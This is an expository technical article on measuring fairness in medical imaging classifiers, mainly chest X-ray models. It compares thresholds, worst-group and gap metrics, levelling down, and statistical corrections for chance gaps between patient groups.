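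The AUROC result has an important limit, because a difference may exist without being significant. In MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC difference in a typical model had to exceed about 0.082 to be significant, even before correcting for the number of tests, so a real difference of 0.05 could easily go unnoticed. The models were also simpler than most, since developers usually train the whole network for the task.

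Two studies of fully trained networks help with that second limit. Sutariya and Petersen trained one DenseNet-121 on MIMIC-CXR and tested it with one image per patient. For "no finding", specificity, and therefore the underdiagnosis rate, differed significantly between race groups, but AUROC did not. The ROC curves for White and Black patients, which plot recall against FPR at every possible threshold, were similar, but the shared threshold put the two groups at different points along them. With only about 35 "no finding" images per race group in their test set, Sutariya and Petersen could have detected only a large AUROC difference.

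The network that Glocker and colleagues trained was tested on a far larger set of 55,262 MIMIC-CXR images. For "no finding", its results differed between race groups by 0.01 in AUROC, 0.06 in recall and 0.08 in FPR, according to figures compiled by Lotfinia and colleagues. This is probably the clearest example of nearly equal ranking with unequal error rates.

### Hospital, view, age and prior risk

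When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the hospitals' test patients, race differences in AUROC became significant in 40 of the 117 models. The mix of hospitals differed greatly between race groups. All the Hispanic or Latino test patients were from Boston, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients were from Stanford, so comparing these two groups largely means comparing two hospitals. Among images without a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), one pooled model falsely reported it in 34% of those from Asian patients but only 11% of those from Hispanic or Latino patients.

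A larger test set also makes smaller differences detectable, which might explain some of the 40. But when the team computed the race difference within each hospital and averaged the two, none of the 117 models had a significant AUROC difference. That test also used patients from both hospitals, so sample size alone probably doesn't explain the 40.

The direction of the X-ray beam can also affect a group's error rates. In a posteroanterior (PA) view, the X-rays enter through the patient's back, usually while the patient stands. In an anteroposterior (AP) view, they enter from the front, often from a portable machine at the bedside of someone too ill to stand. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* analysed 112,104 images from the NIH collection. After adjustment for age and sex, AP images had 3.27 times the odds of a consolidation label (lung tissue filled with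 fluid or pus) and 1.66 times the odds of a pleural effusion label. A model can learn to give AP images higher scores, and a group with more AP images will then get more false alarms.

However, view and age don't seem to explain all of the race difference in FPR. The difference was significant in 114 models when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients within each hospital, and still significant in 88 when they also held view and age band fixed. Part of that drop may come from smaller groups, which make any difference harder to detect.

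Age groups also differed in ranking. Within hospitals, the age difference was significant in 64 models for AUROC and in 116 for FPR, so for many models a new threshold would not remove the whole age gap. Differences between insurance groups were significant in 59 models for AUROC and 116 for FPR, but an insurance gap reported without controlling for age mostly reflects age. People aged 60 or over contributed 81% of the images of Medicare patients, against 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance. When the team compared patients of similar age, the AUROC differences were no longer significant in any model, and the FPR differences were significant in only 18.

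Even a real AUROC difference may reflect the patients more than the model. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used discharge summaries from earlier hospital stays to estimate how likely each MIMIC-CXR patient was to have a disease before the X-ray. Models had a lower AUROC among patients with a high prior probability. When they paired each diseased patient with a disease-free patient of nearly the same prior probability, performance fell substantially. An ordinary AUROC includes many easy comparisons between a chronically ill patient and a generally healthy one. A group in which most people have long medical histories has fewer of these, which could be one reason AUROC differs with age.

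### Ranking patients from different groups

The AUROC of a single group can't reveal a shift, because it never compares patients from different groups. A hospital does compare them when it sorts a reading list by score. The cross-group AUROC measures this. For diseased patients from group *m* and healthy patients from group *n*, with scores *R*, it is

xAUC(*m*, *n*) = Pr(*R*ᵢ > *R*ⱼ | *Y*ᵢ = 1, *G*ᵢ = *m*, *Y*ⱼ = 0, *G*ⱼ = *n*),

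where *G* is the patient's group. In the shifted example, a diseased patient from A outranks a healthy patient from B with probability 0.90. A diseased patient from B outranks a healthy patient from A with probability only 0.80. The two numbers expose the shift without any choice of threshold.

With *k* groups there are *k*² such values, which soon become hard to read. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) proposed one number per group instead, the group-level AUC. It covers every pair of a diseased and a healthy patient in which at least one of the two belongs to the group. They tested it on PREVENT, an equation that estimates the risk of heart disease and stroke, using the records of 166,088 patients. The ordinary AUROC was almost the same for Hispanic or Latino patients (0.781) and others (0.777),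 but the group-level AUC was 0.710 for Hispanic or Latino patients and 0.785 for others.

The simplification mixes the two directions of comparison. If groups A and B have equal size and prevalence, the group-level AUC is 0.85 for both, and the shift disappears again. The number also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. When the same team used the concordance index, a version of AUROC that accounts for when each event happened, the order reversed and Hispanic or Latino patients had the higher value, at 0.841 against 0.775. An evaluator with only a few groups should report the cross-group values themselves.

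### New thresholds on unchanged scores

Pham and colleagues measured the effect of changing only the thresholds. They trained a network on VinDr-CXR with extra weight on rare findings in small patient groups, and set each finding's threshold to maximize its F1 score. Then they kept the network's scores and replaced only the thresholds for the five rarest findings. For each of these, they chose the threshold that gave the highest recall in the worst-off group while keeping precision above a floor. Each finding still had one threshold for all patients. They repeated the experiment on MIMIC-CXR with 13 rare findings.

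| Thresholds for rare findings | VinDr-CXR: FNR | VinDr-CXR: alerts per 100 studies | MIMIC-CXR: FNR | MIMIC-CXR: alerts per 100 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 score | 0.471 | 4.9 | 0.866 | 6.4 |
| Worst-group recall, precision at least 0.10 | 0.313 | 18.2 | 0.811 | 7.1 |
| Worst-group recall, precision at least 0.05 | 0.269 | 38.9 | 0.741 | 19.3 |

An alert here is one rare label that the model gives to a study. With the lowest floor, the model produced about 580 alerts on the 1,500 VinDr-CXR test images. Only 56 rare findings were present, so at least nine in ten alerts were false. The stricter floor seems a better tradeoff on VinDr-CXR, since it keeps about three quarters of the improvement with less than half the alerts. On MIMIC-CXR, the model missed about three quarters of the rare findings even with the lowest floor.

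Changing the thresholds helped the worst-off group more than a well-known training method, Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), did. Group DRO gives more weight during training to whichever group has the highest loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. With ordinary F1 thresholds on VinDr-CXR, it had an FNR of 0.540 on rare findings, compared with 0.665 for standard training. On MIMIC-CXR it was slightly worse than standard training, at 0.888 against 0.859. The new threshold rule, with a floor of 0.05, lowered the MIMIC-CXR figures to 0.806 for Group DRO and 0.773 for standard training.

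The VinDr-CXR figures are rough because each rare finding had only 3 to 19 positive test images. The results by group are even less certain. After the change, the FNR in the worst age group was 0.133, which is lower than the FNR for all patients together. Normally the worst group's FNR would be at least as high as the overall FNR. It was probably lower here because 69% of the test images had no recorded age and were left out of the age groups.

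### One threshold for everyone, or one for each group

Pham and colleagues moved a threshold shared by all groups. A developer can also give each group its own threshold, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016 as a way to equalize error rates. This equalizes them exactly when the groups' scores differ only by a shift. In the example, lowering B's threshold by 0.3 closes both gaps without retraining the model or affecting A. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore advise developers to examine the threshold before retraining a model, though they did not test group-specific thresholds.

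Setting a separate threshold for each group has several practical problems. The hospital has to know each patient's group when the model reads the image, and race is often missing from records. Every patient also belongs to several groups, so separate thresholds for race, age and sex would soon conflict, or multiply if each combination had its own. Thresholds set on small groups are also unreliable. If a developer picks a threshold that gives a recall of 0.80 on 50 diseased validation patients, the standard error is about 0.06, so the true recall could easily be 0.70 or 0.90. That error is as large as the gap between A and B.

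Thresholds may also fail to transfer between hospitals. In MIMIC-CXR, which comes from Boston, Hispanic or Latino patients had the lowest FPR of any race group in 89 of the 117 models, and Black patients seldom had it. In CheXpert, which comes from Stanford and had no Hispanic or Latino test patients, Black patients had the lowest FPR most often. A correction developed on the Boston data might therefore be wrong at Stanford.

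Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, set a separate threshold for each radiograph view, which avoids the need to know a patient's race. In the figures that Lotfinia and colleagues compiled, this reduced the race gap in recall for "any finding" on MIMIC-CXR from 0.077 to 0.042. The gap in false positive rate fell less, from 0.092 to 0.079. The view is recorded in the image file, and thresholds that differ by view are easier to justify than thresholds that differ by race.

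The other alternative is to change the training so that one threshold suits everyone, as Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, tried to do. In each batch of training images, their method looks for the group whose diseased patients score lowest and the group whose disease-free patients score highest. It then adds a penalty when these patients' scores overlap with those of the opposite class. They measured the result with

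EOdds = 1 − ½ (lowest TPR / highest TPR + lowest FPR / highest FPR),

which is 0 when all groups have the same rates. Groups A and B above would get 0.23. On three findings in MIMIC-CXR, the value for race fell from 0.316 to 0.174 and for age from 0.335 to 0.153, while overall AUROC fell by only 0.007. But Kurian and colleagues included only images with at least one of the three findings. Their FPR therefore describes patients who were ill with something else, and the method might do less well on the mix of ill and healthy patients that a hospital sees.

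### When unequal error rates are correct

Pfohl and colleagues argue that unequal error rates often aren't a fault, because even the best possible model for every group will usually have different error rates when the patient populations differ. All of these remedies are based on the assumption that unequal error rates are a fault.

The shifted example can show why. Let *x* be the evidence in an image, with the same distributions in both groups as the scores of group A, and let *p* be a group's prevalence. By Bayes' rule,

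log odds of disease = 1.5*x* − 1.125 + log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

If 30% of group A and 21.5% of group B have the disease, the last term is 0.45 lower in B, which has the same effect as lowering *x* by 0.3. A model that recognizes the group and estimates every patient's risk correctly will produce exactly the gap in the table, 0.80 against 0.71. At the shared threshold, it flags everyone with a risk of at least 27%. To equalize the error rates, the developer would have to lower the threshold to 19% in B and keep it at 27% in A.

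Whether this is fair depends on what the hospital wants. If a missed case does equal harm in both groups, and so does a false alarm, a single risk threshold gives the best decisions for each group. Pfohl and colleagues similarly assume that accurate prediction for every group serves the fairness goal. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues would disagree, because they want equal underdiagnosis rates whatever the prevalence. The disagreement is over whether equal treatment should apply to patients with the same estimated risk or to patients with the same disease.

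In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, models that also received the patient's group usually predicted better for each group when group membership carried extra information about the outcome. But recall and specificity did not both improve, and often one rose while the other fell. A developer who judged these models by recall alone could have rejected the more accurate one.

An evaluator can use calibration to check whether a shift in scores reflects real risk. A model is calibrated in a group if, for example, 30% of the group's patients with a score of 0.3 have the disease. If patients in B are ill more often than patients in A with the same score, the model underestimates B's risk, and a lower threshold for B corrects for that. If patients with the same score are ill equally often in both groups, a lower threshold applies a different standard to B. The reweighting check from Pfohl and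 colleagues does the same for any performance measure if the evaluator reweights the whole test population to match the group's scores.

The calibration check depends on correct labels. If doctors overlooked disease in group B, a model that underestimates B's risk can look well calibrated. A model can also be well calibrated without being useful. If it gives every patient their group's prevalence as a score, it is perfectly calibrated but can't tell ill patients from healthy ones in the same group.

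## Summarising the groups: worst-group performance or best-worst gap

Even after the evaluator has chosen an error and a threshold, which model ranks best can still depend on the summary metric. As before, *Y*ₖ is the base metric in group *k*, and *Ȳ* is the plain average of the group values. The table applies four formulas to the three invented models from earlier. The top row gives each model's recall in groups A, B and C.

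| Summary metric | Formula | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Recall in A, B, C) | | 0.90, 0.84, 0.76 | 0.78, 0.76, 0.74 | 0.94, 0.86, 0.78 |
| Minimum (worst group) | min *Y*ₖ | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Max-min difference (best-worst gap) | max *Y*ₖ − min *Y*ₖ | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Max-min ratio | max *Y*ₖ / min *Y*ₖ | 1.18 | 1.05 | 1.21 |
| Largest deviation from the mean | max abs(*Y*ₖ − *Ȳ*) | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

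The last three formulas come from the collection by Lum and colleagues, who found the difference and the ratio in Fairlearn, Microsoft's software for comparing groups.

The minimum depends only on the worst group, so it stays at 0.76 whether the other groups have a recall of 0.77 or 0.99. The difference and the ratio depend only on the best and worst groups. The difference also doesn't reflect the overall level, since recalls of 0.95 and 0.91 give the same result as recalls of 0.14 and 0.10. The largest deviation depends on every group through the average, but it doesn't show direction. It is 0.10 for recalls of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.90, where one group is well below the others, and also for recalls of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.95, where one group is well above them. None of the four formulas accounts for group size, so the 50 patients in group C count as much as the 1,000 in group A.

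### How a gap shrinks

Model 2 has the smallest difference, ratio and deviation, yet it has the lowest recall in every group. A hospital that replaced model 1 with model 2 would miss 137 more of the 1,250 ill patients: 120 in A, 16 in B and 1 in C. Nobody gains from the smaller gap. (The example assumes that the models raise equally many false alarms. Recall alone can't rank models that differ in this, because a model that flags everybody has a perfect minimum and no gap.)

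Some algebra explains the result. If *H* is the highest group value and *L* the lowest, the gap is *G* = *H* − *L*. When a developer changes the model, the gap changes by

Δ*G* = Δ*H* − Δ*L*.

The gap therefore shrinks if the worst value rises or the best value falls while the other stays the same. From model 1 to model 2, *H* falls by 0.12 and *L* by 0.02, so the gap shrinks by 0.10.

If the best value does not change, Δ*G* = −Δ*L*, so the minimum and the gap rank the two models the same way. The rankings also match if the best and worst values move in opposite directions. They conflict only when both values move in the same direction and the best value moves further. This also happens between Models 1 and 3, where *H* rises by 0.04 and *L* by only 0.02. Model 3 is better for every group, but its gap is wider.

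The same conflict occurs with real models. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Franco, Mahlow et al., 2026) tested classifiers that separate malignant from benign skin lesions in photographs, and compared their performance across three bands of the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from very light skin (type I) to very dark skin (type VI). PanDerm, a large dermatology model, had AUROCs of 0.858, 0.759 and 0.811 from the lightest band to the darkest. A much simpler classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), had 0.847, 0.751 and 0.753. PanDerm was better in all three bands, but its gap was 0.099 and the SVM's was 0.096. The 0.003 difference is negligible in practice, but a table sorted by gap would still list the SVM first.

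Readers also cannot tell from a published gap how well the classifier performs on each group. The racial gap of 0.440 that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found for pneumonia could come from recalls of 0.94 and 0.50, or of 0.46 and 0.02.

### The case for the minimum

The usual argument for worst-group performance comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the people who are worst off. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, a framework for comparing fairness methods on medical images, turned this into a rule for choosing models, known as max-min fairness. If *U*ₛ(*h*) is the performance of model *h* in group *s*, the fairest model is

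*h*\* = argmaxₕ minₛ *U*ₛ(*h*),

the model with the highest minimum. Nobody knows how high the minimum could go, so in practice they call one model fairer than another if its minimum is higher. They consider this rule a better fit for diagnosis than equality between groups, because it agrees better with two principles of medical ethics, to do good and to do no harm. A correct diagnosis for one patient usually takes nothing away from another, so a hospital has no reason to hold back the groups that a model serves well.

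*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* adds two practical arguments for max-min fairness. First, a developer can turn any max-min fair model into one that performs equally for every group by making it worse for the better-served groups, while the reverse is much harder. Second, max-min fairness avoids conflicts between different kinds of equality, such as the one Chouldechova proved between error rates and predictive values, though the evaluator still has to choose the right error to count.

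But the link to "do no harm" is weaker than it looks. A model 4 with a recall of 0.78 in all three groups would find one more patient in C than model 1 and miss 132 more in A and B, yet its worst-group recall would be higher. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) describes max-min fairness as increasing harm to other groups only when necessary. Even if the loss were necessary, few doctors would accept 132 missed diagnoses for one extra detection.

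The minimum also can't separate model 4 from model 3, because it is 0.78 for both, although model 3 finds 176 more patients. Zong and colleagues handle such ties by considering only models that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no available alternative improves one group without making another worse. Model 3 is better than model 4 in groups A and B and equal in C, so this condition removes model 4.

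### The case for the gap

People who prefer the best-worst gap usually do so because they want a model to treat groups equally, as in the equal opportunity criterion of Hardt and colleagues. Worst-group performance does not measure whether a model meets that criterion.

A gap can also reveal an avoidable disadvantage. Models 3 and 4 have the same minimum, but with model 4 the disease may simply be hard to see in anyone. Model 3's recall of 0.94 in group A shows that the software can do much better for some patients, so the developer has reason to ask what went wrong in group C. The training data may have contained too few patients from that group. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) defends comparisons between groups on similar grounds, as a check for structural injustice.

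A best-worst gap shows that a model performs worse in some groups, but not why. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* warns that some tasks are inherently harder in some groups, for example in older patients with several illnesses, and that forcing equal performance there could leave everyone worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, accept equality measures as a warning that a model may be harming some groups, but object to using them to decide which model to deploy.

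The gap matters more when resources are scarce. Zong and colleagues give the example of a model that decides which patients get a limited number of intensive care beds. Better predictions for everybody do not create more beds, so if the model underrates the sick patients in one group, patients from other groups take their places. However, they measure the gap in AUROC, which would miss this problem if one group's scores were all shifted down. For bed allocation, the gap in recall at the actual cutoff, or the cross-group AUROC, would be a better measure.

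### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-served groups worse off without helping the worst-served. The crudest way to do this is to replace some of the model's predictions with coin tosses, which can shrink any gap, as Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) point out in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*. If the replaced share is *q*, a group's recall changes from *Y* to (1 − *q*)*Y* + *q*/2, and the gap shrinks to (1 − *q*) times its old size. Replacing half of model 1's predictions changes the recalls to 0.70, 0.67 and 0.63 and reduces the gap from 0.14 to 0.07. Replacing all of them gives every group a recall of 0.50, which closes the gap but makes the model useless.

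Though hardly anyone would do so on purpose, standard fairness methods can narrow a recall gap partly by lowering recall in the better group. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain why. Suppose a developer wants equal recall with as little loss of accuracy as possible. Changing a prediction loses the least accuracy when the model is least confident about it. The method therefore changes some of these predictions from negative to positive in the group with low recall, and some from positive to negative in the group with high recall. Raising the low group's recall to match the high group's would mean overruling more confident predictions, which would reduce accuracy further.

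Their example is a lung cancer screening model with lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. The developer raises recall for Black patients until any further increase would reduce accuracy too much. The only way to close the remaining gap is to relabel some white patients from high risk to low risk, which means more missed cancers among white patients and no benefit for Black patients.

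*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* trained models to predict "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR, using three methods that penalize differences in scores between ethnic groups, and gradually increased the weight of the penalty. At high weights, the gaps in recall and specificity disappeared, but AUROC fell substantially and calibration got worse. No group was better off, because any rise in recall came with a drop in specificity.

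The levelling-down objection is a moral argument that predates machine learning. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces it to Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp and summarizes it as the claim that less inequality is not desirable if it only brings the better-off down. For example, when a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, which made access equal by leaving both Black and White residents without public pools. The US Supreme Court allowed the closure in 1971.

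Strict egalitarians can reject the objection, because they value equality for its own sake even when it helps nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that few egalitarians are this strict. Most also care about welfare, so they can say that model 2 is better than model 1 in one respect but worse overall. This answer seems right, but it means that the gap can't be the only criterion.

Another defense is that levelling down can force change. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone while the state's marriage law was in dispute, and supporters of same-sex marriage welcomed the move. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could similarly make a model worse for the vendor's most valuable customers until it worked for everyone. They doubt this would usually succeed, since lower performance does not by itself bring reform. In diagnosis, the protest would harm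 the patients whose disease the weakened model missed. A hospital can instead put the same pressure on a vendor by refusing to buy the model.

### Rules that block levelling down

A better remedy is to remove the reward for lowering a group's performance. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose doing this with minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach at least a set recall, or a set value of some other measure. They demonstrated these constraints on Adult, a standard benchmark for predicting people's incomes. Enforcing equal rates of positive decisions lowered the rate for men as it raised the rate for women. Enforcing a minimum rate instead raised the women's rate until it matched the men's, and then raised both together. For the same degree of equality, the minimum rate constraint usually reduced accuracy more than the equal rate constraint did. They showed results only on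 training data, which gives little evidence of how well the constraint would hold for new patients.

Franco and colleagues used a different rule, accepting a method for reducing the gap only if overall AUROC fell by no more than 0.02, a limit they set in advance. Of 24 combinations of model, data set and method, 17 narrowed the gap, but 3 of those 17 exceeded the limit. One of the three was a quantum convolutional neural network (QCNN), simulated on an ordinary computer and trained with a method meant to remove information about skin type. It had the smallest gap in the skin-lesion experiment, 0.011, but its overall AUROC fell from 0.737 to 0.695.

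However, overall performance is a weak safeguard for small groups. Suppose 1,150 of 1,250 ill patients belong to a middle group whose recall stays at 0.84. Recall falls from 0.90 to 0.84 in the best group and from 0.76 to 0.74 in the worst, each with 50 ill patients. The gap shrinks from 0.14 to 0.10 and overall recall drops by only 0.003, so the change would pass a rule like theirs, even though recall fell in two groups and rose in none. Franco and colleagues recognize the problem and leave a version that checks every group to future work.

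The table shows how four possible rules would judge each of the other models as a replacement for model 1.

| Rule for replacing model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap shrinks | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| The minimum rises | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| The gap shrinks and the minimum does not fall | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| The minimum rises and no group loses more than 0.02 | Reject | Accept | Reject |

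Requiring that the worst group not lose performance rejects model 2 but still accepts model 4, which misses 132 more diagnoses in A and B. Only the last rule accepts model 3 and nothing else. It looks like the best of the four for diagnosis, but it lets the gap widen, so the evaluator should keep monitoring the gap as a warning sign. The limit of 0.02 also needs care, because in a group of 50 ill patients it is one person.

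### Ratios of hits and ratios of misses

The difference between two groups has the same size whether the evaluator counts detected or missed patients, but the ratio can change. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments of Machine Learning* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with a recall of 0.75 in a disadvantaged group and 0.90 in a privileged group. The ratio of the recalls is 0.83, while the ratio of the corresponding FNRs, 0.25 and 0.10, is 2.5.

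This matters when an audit has a pass mark. Many researchers borrow the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate may prompt an investigation. Watson and colleagues derive an acceptable range of 0.80 to 1.25 from this rule, but stress that a medical audit should set its limits on clinical and ethical grounds. The same model would pass on recall but fail on FNR if an audit used that range.

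The direction can also reverse a ranking. Here are two invented models, with the larger value on top in each ratio:

| | Recall in the two groups | Difference | Ratio of recalls | Ratio of FNRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Model Y | 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.10 | 1.12 | 3.00 |

Model Y looks fairer on recall and much less fair on FNR. It also misses far fewer patients in both groups. Ratios of error rates tend to make good models look less fair, because the denominators are small. A model that misses 1% of one group and 3% of another has the same FNR ratio as a model that misses 10% and 30%.

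Combined scores can have the same problem. The EOdds score of Kurian and colleagues, which uses ratios of recalls and FPRs, was 0.23 for the two groups whose scores differed only by a shift. It would be 0.11 if it used specificity instead of FPR.

Watson and colleagues mention the difference and the odds ratio as measures without this asymmetry. In their example, the odds of detection are 3 to 1 in one group and 9 to 1 in the other, so the odds ratio is 1/3 for recall and its reciprocal, 3, for FNR. The difference is easier to explain to a clinician, since a difference of 0.15 means 15 more missed patients per 100 who are ill.

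### Which group is worst

Neither the minimum nor the gap identifies the group at the bottom. In the skin-lesion experiment, the QCNN and a quantum version of the support vector machine (QSVM) had almost the same minimum before any attempt to reduce the gap:

| AUROC by skin type | I–II | III–IV | V–VI | Minimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QSVM | 0.858 | 0.671 | 0.900 | 0.671 | 0.229 |
| QCNN | 0.840 | 0.722 | 0.681 | 0.681 | 0.159 |

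The QSVM did worst on medium skin and best on dark skin, while the QCNN did worst on dark skin. The QCNN had the better worst-group performance and the smaller best-worst gap, but a clinic whose patients mostly have dark skin would probably prefer the QSVM. The figures are rough because the test groups were small, and Franco and colleagues computed no confidence intervals for them.

The worst group can also change when a developer retrains a model. Suppose recall is 0.70 for men and 0.85 for women before retraining, and 0.85 for men and 0.72 for women afterwards. The minimum rises by 0.02 and the gap narrows by 0.02, so both summaries improve slightly even though recall for women falls by 13 percentage points. Ferrante and Echeveste advise against looking at only the gap or only the worst group, and recommend also showing the average and the result for every group.

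### More groups, worse numbers

Both summaries depend on how many groups the evaluator examines. Adding a group can lower the worst-group performance but can't raise it. It also can't lower the best group's performance, so the gap can only widen or stay the same.

Replacing a group with its intersections can't raise the minimum recall either, because a group's recall is the average of its subgroups' recalls, weighted by the number of ill patients in each. If women have a recall of 0.80 overall, then either every subgroup of women has 0.80 or at least one is lower and another higher. The same reasoning applies to FPR and accuracy, but not to AUROC, which compares pairs of patients and can be higher in every subgroup than in the whole group. The minimum AUROC can therefore rise when groups are split, unless the evaluator keeps the original groups on the list.

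*One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.65 for men, 0.57 for women, 0.77 for Hispanic patients, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women. An audit by sex alone would have reported a minimum of 0.57 and a gap of 0.08. Including race lowers the minimum to 0.45 and widens the gap to 0.32. If Black women are also counted as a group, the minimum is 0.36 and the gap is 0.41. Part of this gap may be due to differences in prevalence, which affects precision. About 9% of the Black patients died, compared with 13% of all patients. The AUROC for Black patients was 0.86, only slightly below the overall 0.89.

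Conversely, a developer can improve both numbers by merging groups. If model 1's evaluator combined B and C, the merged group would have a recall of 206 out of 250, or 0.82. The minimum would rise from 0.76 to 0.82 and the gap would fall from 0.14 to 0.08, with the same model and the same patients. Merging is sometimes reasonable, because very small groups produce extreme values by chance. Franco and colleagues reduced the six Fitzpatrick types to three bands to get enough patients in each. But gaps from two studies are comparable only if both used the same groups. In the 2020 chest X-ray audit, the average recall gap in MIMIC-CXR was more than three times as large for age as for sex, and some of that difference may exist because the audit had five age bands and only two sexes.

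## Checking the gap against chance in the test set

A test set is a sample of patients, and a different sample from the same hospital would give slightly different results. Suppose a model truly detects 80% of disease in both men and women. In one test set it might find 83 of 100 ill men and 78 of 100 ill women, and in the next 79 men and 82 women. The best-worst gap is 0.05 the first time and 0.03 the second. Because the gap is always the higher value minus the lower one, these opposite results don't cancel out, and the average gap over many test sets is above zero. This average is the chance gap, the gap we should expect from a finite test set when the model truly performs equally well on all groups.

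### How large the chance gap is

The standard error of a group's recall is roughly how far the measured value tends to fall from the true one. It equals √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *r* is the true recall and *n* is the number of ill patients in the group. With a recall of 0.80 and 100 ill patients, the standard error is 0.04. If all groups have the same size, the chance gap is a multiple of the standard error, and the multiple grows with the number of groups.

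| Groups of 100 ill patients, true recall 0.80 | Chance gap in standard errors | Chance gap | Expected worst-group recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.045 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.12 | 0.74 |

A model with a measured worst-group recall of 0.76 across four groups may therefore have a true recall of 0.80 in all of them. Testing four times as many patients would halve the gap expected by chance.

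Splitting the same patients into more groups widens the gap expected from chance, because there are more groups and each one is smaller. In the 2020 chest X-ray audit, the average recall gap in MIMIC-CXR was 3.4 times as large across five age bands as between the sexes. If recall didn't depend on age or sex, chance alone would make the gap across five equal-sized age bands about 3.3 times the gap between two equal-sized sex groups. Lotfinia and colleagues did find real age differences in most of their chest X-ray models, but the 3.4 ratio doesn't show that age matters three times as much as sex.

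In the running example of three models, group C has 50 ill patients. Model 2 detects 37 of them, model 1 detects 38 and model 3 detects 39, so neighboring models in the ranking by worst-group recall differ by only one patient. The chance gaps below assume that each model's true recall in all three groups equals its overall recall.

| | Overall recall | Observed gap | Chance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
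| Model 1 | 0.885 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Model 2 | 0.775 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Model 3 | 0.921 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Model 2's gap is smaller than its chance gap, so a hospital that tested it again on new patients should expect a wider gap, even if the model performs equally well in all groups. The gaps for models 1 and 3 are too large to dismiss as chance. If model 1 performed equally well in all groups, a gap of 0.14 or more would appear in fewer than one test set in a hundred. But the order of models 1 and 3 could easily change, since their gaps would be the same if model 3 had detected one more patient in group C.

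### Correcting the bias

Lum and colleagues showed that the problem affects other summary metrics as well as the best-worst gap. They simulated 5,000 people divided equally among 5 to 150 groups, with true performance values spread evenly between a lower limit and 0.9. All six metrics they examined were too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. An evaluator could therefore conclude that a model performs less equally across speakers of 40 languages than across 15 age bands, even when the true differences are the same size.

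For one of the six, the variance between groups, they could write the error down exactly. If *Y*ₖ is the measured value in group *k*, *K* the number of groups and σₖ the standard error, then

expected variance of the *Y*ₖ = true variance between groups + (1/*K*) Σ σₖ².

The evaluator subtracts the average squared standard error from the variance of the recalls, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. The statistician William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954 for combining experiments. For model 1, the variance of the three recalls is 0.00493 and the average squared standard error is 0.00147. That leaves 0.00346, so the corrected standard deviation between groups is about 0.06. For model 2, the variance of 0.0004 is less than the 0.0016 expected from chance, so the corrected estimate is zero.

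The evaluator also needs an interval around the estimate, but the usual method, the bootstrap, fails here. In a bootstrap, the evaluator draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator recomputes the result, repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. But the measured group values already differ from the true values by chance, and resampling adds more chance variation. With 100 ill patients and a true recall of 0.80, the measured recall has a variance of 0.0016, and the resampled recall has a variance of almost 0.0032. Subtracting the chance variance once therefore removes only about half of the chance variation in the resampled values.

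Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both parts. In each bootstrap sample, with resampled recall *Y*ₖ\* and *n*ₖ patients in the group, they replace the squared standard error with

2*Y*ₖ\*(1 − *Y*ₖ\*)/*n*ₖ − *Y*ₖ\*(1 − *Y*ₖ\*)/*n*ₖ².

They tested the result on simulated data with 100 groups and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90.

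| Simulated situation | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal performance, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal performance, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal performance, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal performance, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The zeros in the first column are unavoidable because the uncorrected variance can be zero only if all 100 groups have exactly the same measured value, so an interval built from it practically never includes zero. A hundred groups is far more than most medical audits use, and the ordinary bootstrap would do less badly with fewer, larger groups. On real data, for a model that predicts incomes from US census records, the uncorrected intervals indicated differences in recall between race groups and between age groups, but the double-corrected intervals included zero for both.

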